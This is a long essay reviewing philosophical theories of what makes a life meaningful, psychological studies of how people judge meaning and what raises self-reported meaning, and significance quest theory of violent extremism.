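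Martela (2022), in *Axiological Values Grounded in Basic Motivational Dispositions*, tries to revive subjectivism by appealing to human nature. Evolution has disposed people to seek certain psychological and social experiences, and Martela distinguishes these implicit "proto-values" from the values we consciously choose. If closeness to others is one such experience, a man who spits alone in his yard may be missing something people generally seek. But if he joined a spitting club, it is less clear what he would still be missing under a theory of this kind.

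Parmer questions Wielenberg's test, in which we consider whether we would be indifferent between a life of eating excrement and the life of a concert pianist. We wouldn't be, but Parmer points out that we may be relying on what *we* care about, since playing the piano would fulfill most of us and eating excrement wouldn't. He thinks we should ask whether the pianist's life is more meaningful for her than the other life is for the man who lives it. Parmer thinks it is, and that his theory can explain why. People can play the piano well, which benefits the practice of piano playing, but nobody can eat excrement well, and nothing benefits from it.

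This explanation is less secure than it looks. Wolf mentions speed-eating contests, whose competitors can eat well or badly. Someone who can be good at eating hot dogs could be good at eating other things. Long-distance spitting has techniques and records, so it can pass Parmer's test more easily. Parmer accepts that even Sisyphus's life would be somewhat meaningful, since Sisyphus could discover a better path up the hill and come to care about taking it. He adds that rolling the stone isn't futile for Sisyphus, because he wants to roll it over and over, and he succeeds. That is a fair point about futility, and many people walk just for the sake of walking. But they don't usually build their lives around a single walk, and Wolf can say that Sisyphus succeeds at something that isn't worth so much effort.

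Parmer tries to explain why some pursuits give more meaning than others. He compares the pianist with a man devoted to flip cup, a drinking game, and suggests that the difference is how long each pursuit can keep making someone more fulfilled. A pianist always has more to learn about music, but a flip-cup player soon has nothing left to learn. Parmer accepts that a master pianist who never changed again would add no further meaning to her life by playing, and might reasonably have a midlife crisis. His standard also seems to imply that a man who spends six months learning to look after his dying brother gains less meaning than someone who spends forty years perfecting card tricks, which is harder to accept. Parmer says that he can only begin to address the question of degrees, and this example suggests that time can't be the whole answer.

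### Groups and ideal judges

Hybrid theorists and objectivists can explain what is wrong with these lives by saying that spitting and hair-keeping have too little worth. But then they need an account of worth, and the main reason to doubt their views is that Wolf, by her own admission, lacks one. She finds radically objective accounts, on which value doesn't depend on the needs and capacities of any conscious being, implausible and obscure. So she considers two positions between those accounts and subjectivism, and rejects both as they stand.

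One view is that a thing has value if a community values it. The Stanford Encyclopedia names Stephen Darwall, Berit Brogaard and Barry Smith, and Wai-hung Wong among philosophers who base meaning on the attitudes of a group. This view seems to explain why hair-keeping doesn't make the hair-keeper's life meaningful, since nobody shares his interest. But groups can also value trivial things, as spitting competitions show. If five hundred others took up hair-keeping and formed a society, it would be strange if his life became more meaningful for that reason. Wolf objects that if one person can be mistaken about value, so can five, or five thousand. She adds that the history of art and morals suggests whole societies have been wrong.

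A defender could reply that numbers do sometimes make this kind of difference. One English speaker can be wrong about what "Tuesday" means, but English speakers as a whole can hardly be. So Wolf's question about the five thousand isn't decisive without her point about history. That point is strong, though, because we readily say that a society that admired slaveholders was mistaken, and we don't say this about a society with a different word for Tuesday. The group view also implies that the lonely inventor's work has no worth until others appreciate it, unless we let a group that doesn't exist yet set the standard.

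The other position is that a thing has value if an imaginary judge who was sufficiently rational, perceptive, sensitive and knowledgeable would value it. Wolf, borrowing Mill's phrase, calls this figure "a competent judge". She thinks this position is more promising, because an ideal judge could disagree with everyone alive. But she asks how the judge's response is related to the value. If the response makes the thing valuable, it is hard to see why an imaginary judge's approval should create value when real people's approval can't. If the judge only detects value that is already there, we still don't know what value is.

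One answer is that the judge lacks the ignorance and prejudice that make us distrust real people's opinions. This explains why we might defer to her, but it fits better with her detecting value than with her creating it. The requirement that she be "sensitive" is also suspicious. If it means that she responds to things that really are valuable, the account is circular, and if it means only that she has strong and subtle feelings, she might have them about spitting. A judge who reliably detected value could still help someone who only wanted to find out which pursuits have worth.

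Wolf calls the objectivity of value "an unsolved problem in philosophy". That should make us less confident in hybrid and objective theories, but it doesn't prove subjectivism, because people can recognize many things they can't yet explain. Subjectivists also have more to explain than they tend to acknowledge. Suppose a woman loves her garden deeply but believes that love contributes nothing to the meaning of a life. If Frankfurt is right that love does contribute meaning, she is mistaken. He then has to explain what, other than her own opinion, makes his claim true.

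### What a person could still get wrong

As Parmer points out in reply to Smuts and Kauppinen, most subjectivists can accept that people are sometimes mistaken about how meaningful their own lives are. These subjectivists think that meaning depends on facts about the person, and people can be wrong about those facts too. George Bailey, for instance, was wrong about how much his work benefited his town, which is one of the factors in Parmer's own theory.

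Chastain distinguishes theories of subjective *state* from theories of subjective *authority*. A state theory requires the person to be in a certain condition, whatever she thinks of it, while an authority theory lets her decide whether her life is meaningful. Taylor's early view is a state theory, because if the injected Sisyphus read Taylor's book and disagreed with it, Taylor would have to say that Sisyphus was wrong about his own life.

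| What makes her life meaningful | How she could be wrong about whether it is |
|---|---|
| Her judgment that it is meaningful | She couldn't be |
| Her experience of it as meaningful (Hauskeller) | Not while she has the experience, though she may describe it badly |
| Wanting to do what she does (Taylor's early view) | She may misjudge what she wants, or think that wanting isn't enough |
| Loving something (Frankfurt) | She may not realize how much she cares until she nearly loses it |
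| Desires central to her identity (Svensson) | She may mistake a passing wish for one of these, or, if they must come true, think that they have when they haven't |
| Judging that she has good reason to value something (Calhoun) | She may make this judgment and not see that it is enough |
| Becoming more fulfilled (Parmer) | She may be wrong about whether she is doing any good, or about how her cares have changed |

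A sincere and accurate report of felt meaning would settle whether a person's life is meaningful only on the views in the first two rows, and on the first only if she judges her life by how it feels. The other views would require different questions, and sometimes evidence the person doesn't have. Wolf's trapped housewife might report very little meaning, but since she loves her husband and children, Frankfurt would have to say her life has a good deal of it. A man who has taken LSD might get the highest possible score for felt meaning during an hour in which he cares about nothing in particular.

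Even on Hauskeller's view, a single questionnaire may not be enough to measure the meaning of a life. George's experience of his life changed completely in one night, and it would be odd to say that the meaning of his whole life did too. Hauskeller could avoid this by counting how George experienced his life over many years. But then George's answers on the bridge would directly describe only that night, and he would have to recall the other years while in despair.

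## How do ordinary people judge whether a life is meaningful?

Philosophers who disagree about Sisyphus or the man with 3,732 hairs eventually appeal to what seems right. Wolf openly starts from common beliefs, and psychologists can check what those beliefs are. They usually write vignettes, short descriptions of invented people, then vary the details and ask readers how meaningful each life is. The scores record how readers judge someone else's life, so they differ from reported meaning, which is how meaningful people say their own lives feel.

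### Happily copying the dictionary

In six experiments published in 2022, Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson asked a total of 2,539 participants to judge how meaningful a character's life was. They looked separately at how interested, engaged and fulfilled the character felt and at the objective conditions of the character's life, such as its effects on other people. Each independently affected how meaningful participants judged the life to be. Participants thought good feelings made a life more meaningful even when they came from something as senseless as copying out the dictionary by hand.

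None of the main theories predicts this pattern. A subjectivist wouldn't expect effects on other people to matter if the character's feelings stay the same, and a pure objectivist wouldn't expect the feelings to matter. Wolf would expect both to matter, but only together. On her view, a man who copies *War and Peace* gains no meaning from loving the task, but the participants seem to think he gains some.

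Wolf can partly reply that a participant can think the contented copyist's life is *more* meaningful than the bored copyist's without thinking that either life is meaningful, just as one puddle can be deeper than another without being deep. Participants may also have assumed details that the story left out, such as that someone who finds copying the dictionary fulfilling is learning a lot of words.

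Participants did not think that characters who did serious wrong had meaningful lives, even when those characters felt fulfilled. One such character, as Huang (2020) describes the case in *Whose Life is More Meaningful*, funds terrorist killing. So participants apparently treat a harmful passion differently from a pointless one.

Fuhrer and Cova tested Wolf's ideas more directly in 2023, along with an objection that Kauppinen had raised against her. Their participants attributed more meaning to the lives of people who were competent, successful and engaged in valuable and important goals. The importance of success fits Koethe's point about Gauguin's talent. In another study by Fuhrer and Cova, judgments of meaning depended not only on which events a life contained but also on their order and whether they formed a coherent whole. Metz's theory includes a similar idea, that the bad parts of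 a life should lead to better ones. Fuhrer and Cova's participants also gave morality a good deal of weight, as Prinzing and colleagues' did.

### Helping others and helping oneself

In a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Huang asked 96 American online workers about four ordinary men. Each man's activities brought him either much or little wealth, recognition and personal growth, and helped other people either a lot or a little. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each man's life was meaningful and that it was happy.

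| | Meaningful | Happy |
|---|---|---|
| Helps many people, gains a lot himself | 6.11 | 6.01 |
| Helps many people, gains little himself | 5.83 | 4.98 |
| Helps few people, gains a lot himself | 4.21 | 5.32 |
| Helps few people, gains little himself | 3.53 | 3.52 |

Helping others raised judged meaning by about two points, whatever the man gained for himself. His own gains raised it by 0.28 if he helped many people and by 0.68 if he helped few. A hybrid theorist might have expected the opposite, since she thinks personal rewards should count for more when they come from something worthwhile. But his gains were wealth and recognition, not fulfillment, and a rating already near 6 has little room to rise.

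The wording of the vignettes also makes the main result less surprising. Huang told participants that the helpful men's activities "spread kindness" and help to solve essential social problems, so we would expect them to give high scores.

Two other studies in the thesis avoid some of this problem. In one, 94 people rated fifteen jobs, from drug dealer to doctor. A job's benefit to society predicted its judged meaning much better than its benefit to the worker did (coefficients of .62 and .17), while the two predicted judged happiness about equally well (.21 and .27). In the other, participants wrote advice for a stranger they believed was real. When the stranger wanted more meaning, 54 percent of the answers mentioned activities that would affect other people, such as volunteering, and 29 percent mentioned activities that would mainly benefit the stranger. When the stranger wanted more happiness,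 the figures were 29 and 51 percent.

These results fit an idea Huang takes from *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life* (Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues, 2013), which links meaning to being a giver and happiness to being a taker. All of Huang's participants were American online workers, however, so it was worth asking a broader group.

### A survey of the Dutch

In January 2026, the economists Berendsen, Dur and Kesternich put similar questions to 2,608 working-age adults in the Netherlands, drawn from a panel that represents the Dutch population well. They report the results in *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (2026), a different work from Metz and Seachris's debate of the same title. The survey used open questions, vignettes and self-ratings, so readers can compare what people say about meaning in general, about strangers and about themselves.

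Participants answered an open-ended question about what they find important for a life with meaning. The researchers had a language model pick out ten common themes and then mark which of them each answer contained. Helping others came up in 53 percent of answers, contributing to society in 43 percent, friendship and social connection in 41 percent, family in 36 percent and useful work in 32 percent. Only 13 percent mentioned enjoyment, and 3 percent religion. For a happy life, the most common themes were close relationships (55 percent), health (41 percent) and romantic love (24 percent). Relationships appear on both lists, but people tended to write about being supportive when describing a meaningful life and about feeling loved when describing a happy one.

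Each respondent rated vignettes of three invented 40-year-olds. The researchers randomly varied each person's gender, partner, children, income, line of work and motivation (strong dedication to the work or mainly earning a living). Respondents also rated their own lives from 0 to 10. The table shows the difference in points associated with each characteristic, holding the others constant. Other kinds of work are compared with work in industry.

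| | Stranger's meaning | Stranger's happiness | Own meaning | Own happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Children | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Dedication to work | 0.58 | 0.53 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Top rather than bottom quarter of incomes | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Healthcare | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| Education | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Army | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
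| Finance | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.08 |

The effect of a high income on how meaningful a stranger's life seemed was too small to distinguish from zero, although the researchers had predicted an increase. Having children made a stranger's life seem more meaningful but no happier. Working in healthcare had the largest effect on judged meaning, at about two-fifths of a standard deviation.

These are averages, and individual ratings varied widely around them. Together, the listed details explain only about 6 percent of the variation in judged meaning. Some of the rest is probably due to people using the scale differently, but the details still don't predict very well how a particular respondent would rate a particular stranger.

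Dedication had a large effect, and it is the survey factor closest to Wolf's subjective condition. A hybrid theorist would predict that dedication adds more meaning in a hospital than in a less worthwhile job. Berendsen and colleagues estimated one average effect of dedication across all kinds of work, which can't confirm or refute that prediction. They plan to release their data, so someone could test the prediction.

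Men thought that having children raised the meaning of a man's life by 0.47 points, while women thought it did so by only 0.15. The researchers conclude that women underestimate what children contribute to men's lives. This is reasonable if the subject is felt meaning, since men are better placed to know how fatherhood feels, and the link between children and self-rated meaning didn't differ significantly between the sexes. But if a life's meaning also depends on its worth, men are no better placed than women to judge that worth.

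### Does morality affect happiness too?

Answers to open-ended questions can leave out part of a concept. Yang (2025), who supervised Huang's thesis, gives an example in *Navigating Happiness and Meaning in Life*. When she and her colleagues asked 100 adults what happiness means, 99 mentioned things like watching movies or spending time in nature, and one mentioned kindness. Then the researchers described a man who enjoys himself daily and always has what he wants, but is unkind to others. Most adults said he wasn't happy, and even four- and five-year-olds tended to agree.

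*The Folk Concept of the Good Life* reports a different result. Its vignettes describe people who wrong outsiders with the approval of their own society. For a large majority of participants, bad character strongly reduced the judgment that someone had a good life but did not affect whether he seemed happy or well off. Perhaps the stories explain the difference, since a man who is mean to everyone he meets is easier to imagine as secretly lonely than a man whose neighbors admire what he does.

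This disagreement affects how we should interpret the case of the man who funds terrorists. If disapproval also lowers people's ratings of happiness, their low ratings of his life's meaning may partly express a general reluctance to say anything good about him. If it doesn't, the low ratings are better evidence about the concept of meaning in particular.

### One's own life and other people's

Wolf noticed that people tend to judge their own lives by how they feel and other people's by what they did. This could mean they use one standard for themselves and another for everyone else. Huang left open whether her participants would judge themselves the same way they judged the four men.

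In *Lay beliefs about meaning in life*, Heintzelman, Mohideen and colleagues (2020) had 103 online workers fill in the presence scale about themselves and again about "the average person". The workers' ratings averaged 4.54 for themselves and 3.76 for the average person, and 71 percent rated themselves higher. Despite the difference in scores, they may have applied the same standard to themselves and others. When they rated the reworded statements, such as one saying that the average person understands his or her life's meaning, they were also guessing how other people see their own lives rather than judging whether those lives are meaningful.

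In their second study, Heintzelman and colleagues asked 1,719 people in eight countries, mostly students, to rate how important six things were to their own experience of meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. Relationships came first (4.56), followed by happiness (4.45), while helping others came fifth (4.03). Religious faith came last overall, though it averaged 4.39 in Angola and 1.75 in Japan. The Dutch participants, who were describing a meaningful life in general, mentioned helping others most often and rarely mentioned enjoyment. People may therefore give more weight to how things feel when they think about their own lives than when they think about meaningful lives in general. The comparison is rough because the samples and questions were different, and people in the second study still rated helping others as important.

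The Dutch survey allows a better comparison because the same people rated strangers' lives and their own. Berendsen and colleagues emphasize how similar the results were, and the results for having children were indeed similar. But working in healthcare or education was associated with only about half as much extra meaning in people's own lives as in strangers', while having a partner was associated with more than twice as much. This is roughly what we would expect if Wolf were right. Dedication to work doesn't fit, since it mattered a lot when people rated strangers and not at all when they rated themselves, but the data on respondents' own dedication came from an earlier survey and were missing for 45 percent of the sample.

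These differences have other possible explanations. Respondents knew only a few facts about each stranger, so "works in healthcare" stood out. A nurse rating her own life also knows about the night shifts, the paperwork and her sister's illness. Nurses were also not randomly assigned to their jobs, so they may differ from factory workers in other ways that affect their answers.

Usefulness to others also affects how meaningful people find their own activities. Yang reports that people found a dull photo-sorting task more meaningful when they thought it would help fight a pandemic than when they did it for a small reward. The evidence therefore suggests a difference in emphasis more than two separate standards, one for people's own lives and one for the lives of others. Even that difference could come from a single standard that includes both feeling and worth, since people know how their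 own lives feel but usually have to judge a stranger by what he does.

### What agreement can show

If most people think the contented dictionary copyist gains some meaning, Wolf can't claim her theory matches the ordinary concept exactly. She could still say it improves on that concept, but she would need an argument that doesn't rest on what people find obvious.

The Dutch respondents rated the importance of leading a meaningful life at 7.4 out of 10 on average, and 73 percent said their ideas about it influence their choices. This supports Wolf's claim that interest in meaning is pervasive, although 53 percent rated happiness as more important. The results don't show whether people want their lives to have worth or only want to feel that they do, because a person who wanted either could give the same answers.

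Agreement about a concept doesn't show that anything fits it. A survey in 1600 might have found that Europeans largely agreed about what makes someone a witch, but there were no witches. Someone who doubts that worth exists can likewise accept every result in this section and say that people agree about a fiction.

Even if worth exists, people can misjudge who has achieved it. In the Dutch survey, parents thought that children add twice as much meaning to a life as non-parents did. Perhaps raising children had taught them something, or perhaps they wanted to think well of a choice they couldn't undo. But workers in finance rated finance no more favorably than anyone else did, so self-flattery can't fully explain how people judge meaning. People without a personal stake can be wrong too. Obstetricians in the 1840s, given a vignette about a colleague who spent his career urging them to wash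 their hands, would probably have rated his life well below their own.

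## What raises reported meaning?

People can also misjudge the worth of their own lives, and psychologists have learned about this by trying to change people's scores. If scores rose only when people did something worthwhile, playing cheerful music couldn't raise them. Several experiments seem to show that scores rise for other reasons, though some are much better evidence than others.

### Good moods

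*Positive Affect and the Experience of Meaning in Life* (King, Hicks and colleagues, 2006) reports six studies of "positive affect", psychologists' term for pleasant feelings such as cheerfulness and enjoyment. Among 568 students, mood predicted reported meaning better than the students' ratings of their goals did. In a diary study, people rated their mood and the meaning in their lives every day for five days. Their average mood predicted their later reports of meaning in life better than their daily ratings of meaning did.

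These correlations don't show that good moods raise scores, since a sense of meaning might also cheer people up. So King and colleagues ran experiments. In one, a computer flashed fifty words at the edge of each student's vision for a fiftieth of a second each. Some students got happy words such as "jovial" and others got neutral ones such as "hubcap". The students shown happy words averaged 14.25 out of a possible 21 on three statements about meaning, and the others averaged 11.34, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. But the experiment had only 42 students, and the result passed the usual statistical threshold only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The words also had no effect on mood, so at most the experiment shows that thoughts of happiness raise scores.

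A second experiment, with 194 students, did change mood. Some students read about finding a lost child in a park, returning her to her parents and being hailed as a hero. Others read about causing a car crash that killed a baby, or about a student's plans for the day. Half of each group were then reminded that the story might have affected their mood. The rescue story raised reported meaning only among students who got no reminder. The effects were small. Mood explained about 3 percent of the variation in scores, and its interaction with the reminder explained another 4 percent. The evidence for the interaction is stronger than the evidence for an overall effect of mood. King and colleagues report a p-value of .04 for the overall effect, but their test statistic implies about .07.

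They included the reminder to test the explanation that people asked a vague question about their lives treat their current feelings as evidence. In a well-known older study, people rated their lives as more satisfying on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless something had reminded them of the weather. Another explanation is that good moods broaden people's thinking and help them see how their lives fit together. A reminder shouldn't interfere with that, so the result favors the first explanation. However, King and Hicks later reported that the link between mood and meaning was stronger when people were told to answer carefully than when they had to answer fast, which we would not expect if they were only using mood as a shortcut. If felt meaning is partly a matter of pleasant feelings, as Kauppinen thinks, a careful person *should* take some of her feelings into account.

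The rescue story may have made students feel that they mattered, as well as cheering them up, because they imagined doing something extremely worthwhile. Either way, their scores rose although none of them had rescued a child.

A good mood doesn't make every task feel more meaningful. In the last of the six studies, 99 students either read an inspirational passage or counted the letter *e* in it, working backward from the end so that the content wouldn't distract them. The readers rated their task at 4.32 out of 7 for meaning, and the counters rated theirs at 2.65. Readers in better moods found their task more meaningful, while counters in better moods found theirs less meaningful. King and colleagues suggest that a good mood makes people more sensitive to whether a situation offers any meaning. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that felt meaning responds to worth.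 But the researchers hadn't assigned the moods. They had tried to and failed, possibly because the room had no air conditioning during a heat wave. Counting letters is also an easy case, because people can more easily notice that it is pointless than that their career is.

Good moods seem to raise reported meaning most in people who lack other sources of meaning. King, Heintzelman and Ward (2016) report in *Beyond the Search for Meaning* that people who are lonely, poor or without religious faith can rate their lives about as meaningful as other people do if they are in a "pretty good mood". Hicks, Schlegel and King (2010) suggest this happens because people are strongly motivated to see their lives as meaningful, so when something reminds them of loneliness, they look for reassurance elsewhere and rely more on how cheerful they feel.

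Other experimenters have raised scores with happy music, happy memories and newspaper comics. This makes the effect of mood more credible, but King or Hicks was an author on every experiment they cite for it, so independent replications would be more reassuring. The effect also may not last. When King and colleagues followed people for two years, mood did not predict later meaning, and meaning did not predict later mood.

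Things other than mood also raise reported meaning. In *With reverence, actions have bounds* (2026), schoolchildren who had just done a task meant to deplete their mental resources reported more meaning if the experimenters then made them feel awe. Scores averaged 5.09 for positive awe, 5.30 for negative awe and 4.59 for a control group, and the differences between groups explained 9 percent of the variation. Among children who hadn't done the task, the effect of awe narrowly missed statistical significance. In *Exposure to authoritarian values leads to lower positive affect, higher negative affect* (2021), exposure to an ideology worsened people's moods but raised their reported meaning.

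### Trees in the right order

In *Encounters With Objective Coherence and the Experience of Meaning in Life*, Heintzelman, Trent and King (2013) showed people sixteen photographs of trees, four from each season, and asked them to judge the contrast in each picture. People who saw the seasons in a repeating order then rated their lives as more meaningful than people who saw them in a random order. In two further experiments, people read groups of three words. In some groups, such as "coin, quick, spoon", all three words are linked to an unstated fourth word (silver), while in others, such as "coin, big, tennis", the words share no such link. Reading the linked groups also seemed to raise ratings of meaning.

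The researchers propose that the feeling of meaning works as a signal of order. A person feels more meaning when her surroundings are predictable, and when the feeling is weak, she looks for patterns she has missed. They think the feeling might have evolved because this could help people survive. But a well-run prison is also extremely predictable, so if they are right, the feeling could work exactly as it should and still have little to do with worth.

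The experiments have not replicated well. Ratner, Burrow and Thoemmes (2016) repeated two of them in *The effects of exposure to objective coherence on perceived meaning in life*, using the original materials and larger samples, after publicly registering their plans. The table gives the difference between the orderly and disorderly groups in standard deviations (*d*). A negative number means the orderly group reported less meaning.

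| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of trees | 137 people, *d* = 0.37 | 478 people, *d* = 0.06 |
| Groups of words | 169 people, *d* = 0.44 | 291 people, *d* = −0.10 |

Neither replication found a significant difference. Two of the researchers had already failed three times to find the effect with slightly different versions of the tree experiment. They warn that a failed replication doesn't prove there is no effect. When they pooled their results with all four original experiments, a small effect remained (*d* = 0.25), but the original results and the replications differed so much that the average may not describe either.

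There was also reason to doubt the original results before anyone tried to replicate them. Ratner and colleagues estimated that three of the four original experiments each had only about a 50 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they reported, and the fourth about 80 percent. If those estimates are right, all four would succeed only about one time in ten. King and Hicks describe the original results in their 2021 review without mentioning the failed replications. For now, we don't know whether orderly pictures raise reported meaning.

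Mood predicted reported meaning much better in the same data. Each extra point of positive mood on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.43 more points of reported meaning in one replication and 0.56 in the other. These are only correlations, but they were found by a separate group of researchers who were looking for something else.

### Routine, nostalgia and company

Evidence from daily life supports the idea about order somewhat better than the tree photographs do. People asked about their lives at various moments of the day reported more meaning while following their usual routines. King and Hicks think this helps explain why a sense of meaning is so common, since most days include routines like morning coffee or a favorite television show. But nobody assigned the routines at random, and a regular family dinner may feel meaningful because of the family rather than the routine.

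Nostalgia is supposed to raise reported meaning by connecting a person's present self with her past, so that her life seems to form a whole. In experiments, people who recalled a nostalgic event or listened to sentimental music then reported more meaning. However, King and Hicks also describe a 2020 series of studies by Newman and colleagues, who found that when nostalgia arose naturally, it went along with bad moods and less reported meaning. Both findings could be true, just as people who take aspirin have more headaches than people who don't, even though aspirin helps. Perhaps people likewise become nostalgic when they feel adrift, and the nostalgia then comforts them a little. Or perhaps a person chooses a pleasant memory when an experimenter asks for a nostalgic one, while the memories that come to her on their own are sadder. Under either explanation, recalling a childhood summer has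 not made her present life more worthwhile.

Being left out lowers reported meaning. Heintzelman and King describe experiments in which people rated their lives as less meaningful after a single rejection by someone working for the experimenters. The same happened after a computer game called Cyberball, in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. In similar experiments, exclusion made people's existence seem less meaningful even when they knew that a computer controlled the other players, or when the other players belonged to a group they despised. Increasing people's sense of belonging raises reported meaning. According to King and Hicks, the most consistent result of exclusion is that people feel they matter less, which would explain the drop in reported meaning.

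These findings come from more than one laboratory and from several methods, so they are among the more reliable in the field. They also show that a minor event can change a score. A nurse who gets no throws in Cyberball may report less meaning in her life, although she has done no less for her patients than before the game.

### Does helping others raise scores?

Many studies connect reported meaning with things that plausibly have worth. Steger (2017), in *Meaning in Life and Wellbeing*, notes that people most often name relationships when researchers ask what makes their lives meaningful. People report more meaning on days when they feel closer to others, and more if they think their families are close. Those who report more meaning also volunteer and donate more.

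King and Hicks describe a 2018 study by Martela and colleagues in which "beneficence" predicted reported meaning even after the researchers controlled for mood and other psychological needs. Beneficence here means the *belief* that one has had a positive impact on others, so the study does not show that doing good raises scores. George Bailey would have scored low on beneficence when he stood on the bridge, and a preacher who ruined his followers with bad financial advice might score high. The correlation could be just as strong if everyone were wrong about how much good they did.

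Volunteering and donating are better evidence because they are actions, not only beliefs people hold about themselves. Still, a volunteer may spend a month painting a school that didn't need paint, and a donor may support a charity that wastes the money. People who already feel their lives are meaningful may also have more energy for volunteering. Neither Steger nor King and Hicks describe a study that compared people's scores with what their help had achieved.

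The photo-sorting experiment that Yang reports has the same limitation, since the experimenters could have convinced people that the task was useful whether or not it was.

The correlations may still be related to worth. Most people who think they are helping their friends probably are, and a woman who feels close to her children usually does a great deal for them. In ordinary life, people's belief that they are useful is some evidence that they are. It is weaker evidence when the people they are trying to help live far away or are too polite to complain.

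### Poor countries and rich ones

In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, Oishi and Diener (2014) used the 2007 Gallup poll of 137,678 people. They found that people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich countries to say that their lives had meaning, although people in rich countries were much more satisfied with their lives. The pattern has exceptions, such as the United States, where at least 90 percent said yes, as in Sierra Leone and Malawi. France and Japan were among the countries with the lowest figures. If wealth gave people more opportunities to do worthwhile things and scores followed worth, we might expect people in rich countries to report more meaning, not less.

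Oishi and Diener found that people in poorer countries were more religious, and that this statistically accounted for part of the difference in meaning, even after they controlled for education, birth rates and individualism. Religious faith can give people an explanation for suffering, a set of purposes and a place in a larger plan, so it could support every part of felt meaning. The Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, a press release about the research, goes further and says that countries lose a sense of meaning as they grow richer and religion becomes less central. But the poll compared different countries and didn't follow any of them as it grew richer.

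Within countries, however, richer people tend to report somewhat more meaning than poorer people. Similarly, according to *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* (2023), individuals who report more meaning tend to be more satisfied with their lives, but across countries, average meaning and average life satisfaction have a correlation of −0.33. The same article notes that religious people are typically happier than others, although the most religious countries are less happy. This may be because hardship leads people to religion, which relieves only some of their unhappiness.

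These findings don't show whether lives in poorer countries have more worth. Perhaps more people there spend their days growing food and looking after relatives, and their answers reflect it. If God exists and has given people purposes, some believers may be right about the meaning they report. If not, faith may raise scores even if the purposes it describes aren't real. The poll results are compatible with both possibilities.

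Respondents might also understand the question differently in different languages, or be reluctant to tell an interviewer that their lives have no meaning. The release, which Psychologie Aktuell reprinted, also reports that richer countries had higher suicide rates. This suggests that differences in how people answer surveys don't fully explain the gap between rich and poor countries, although suicide has many causes. Newer data could at least improve on Gallup's yes-or-no question. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1* (2025) describes the Global Flourishing Study, which asked 202,898 people in 22 countries to rate "I understand my purpose in life" from 0 to 10.

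### How closely do scores follow worth?

King and Hicks end their review with a list of unanswered questions, including "Are There Objective Cues to the Meaningful Life?" Here "objective" means observable by other people. Strangers who watch someone can judge her reported meaning better than chance, and they tend to find people with high scores more appealing. King and Hicks want to know what the strangers are noticing. It might be an easy smile or a way of talking about the future. Both could be excellent cues to how meaningful a life feels without showing whether it has worth, since the cult member who works for his guru's collection of Rolls-Royces may display both.

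King and Hicks acknowledge this limit. In discussing the feeling that one's life matters, they say the key is "not whether ratings reflect reality" but whether they reflect the person's own assessment. They add that narcissism, which involves an inflated sense of one's own importance, goes along with higher scores on every part of felt meaning. We wouldn't expect that if scores closely followed how much people actually mattered to others.

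Even people who define meaning as a feeling find the distinction hard to avoid. King, Heintzelman and Ward write that bad things happen when people "(mistakenly) feel their lives are meaningless", and they describe a man who killed himself and whose friends can't believe he didn't know what he had meant to them. They are surely right about such cases, but a man whose life feels meaningless can be mistaken only if its meaning is more than his feeling.

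For most people, reported meaning and worth probably go together to some extent. Friendship, family and useful work tend to raise scores, and they are among the things philosophers most often count as worthwhile. But the connection looks loose. In the Dutch survey, people working in healthcare had only slightly higher self-rated meaning than people working in industry, and having a partner made nearly as much difference. This is a rough test, because healthcare isn't always more worthwhile than manufacturing, but a measure that closely followed worth would presumably show a bigger gap.

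A story or a computer game can easily separate reported meaning from objective meaning for a few minutes, though the changes are mostly small. A lasting separation would need lasting causes, and these aren't rare. Suppose the clerk whose timesheets go to the shredder has a steady routine, friendly colleagues, a cheerful temperament and a firm belief that someone needs his work. He has most of what raises scores in these studies. His belief is false, but there is no reason to expect his score to fall until he finds out.

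## Do extremist, cultic and conspiracist commitments make life feel meaningful?

In 2011, the Norwegian far-right extremist Anders Breivik killed more than seventy people, most of them at a summer camp. He wrote in his manifesto that he had "never in [his] life felt that [he had] done anything more meaningful". Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2016) quote him in *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism* to illustrate their view that extreme actions can restore a threatened sense of significance.

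Breivik was writing propaganda and had reasons to exaggerate. Even if he meant it, he may have felt significant before he became an extremist. Whether people who lack significance seek out extreme commitments is a separate question from whether those commitments make their lives feel more meaningful. Someone may seek significance in an extreme commitment and not find it, while someone who already feels significant may take one up for other reasons and then find life more meaningful.

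### Need, narrative and network

The best-known theory of why people seek such commitments is significance quest theory, developed by Arie Kruglanski and many colleagues. In *Terrorism—A (Self) Love Story*, Kruglanski, Bélanger and colleagues (2013) define personal significance as the sense that one's life has meaning by the values of one's society. They connect it with what Rousseau called *amour propre*, a concern with how one looks to people one respects. This significance is only part of felt meaning. A hermit might find that his life makes sense and has a purpose without caring whether anyone thinks well of him. *Systematic review of search for meaning in life assessment tools* (2025) makes a similar distinction between searching for meaning and seeking significance, and finds that existing scales often conflate them.

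According to the theory, a person comes to violence roughly as follows:

1. Something activates her need for significance. *From Oppression to Violence* lists three possible triggers: a loss of significance, such as humiliation; the threat of a loss, such as possible rejection; and the chance of a large gain, such as becoming a hero or a martyr.
2. The need becomes so strong that it crowds out her other concerns. *The 3T model of military veteran radicalization and extremism* compares it to hunger, which can drive someone to steal if she sees no acceptable way to get food.
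3. A narrative, usually an ideology, tells her how to earn significance. It leads to violence if it says that the way to earn significance is to attack her group's enemies.
4. A network of people she trusts accepts the narrative, which makes it more believable, and honors those who act on it.

*Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession* explains that this kind of imbalance is usually brief (hunger, for example, ends when a person eats), but that the narrative and the network can sustain it in violent extremists for a long time.

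The theory also has to explain why someone who wants to matter would plant a bomb rather than organize a petition. Jasko and colleagues suggest that violence may seem more effective, and that it is an unambiguous sign of commitment because it requires so much sacrifice. People who give up their freedom for a cause leave themselves and others little doubt that they care about it.

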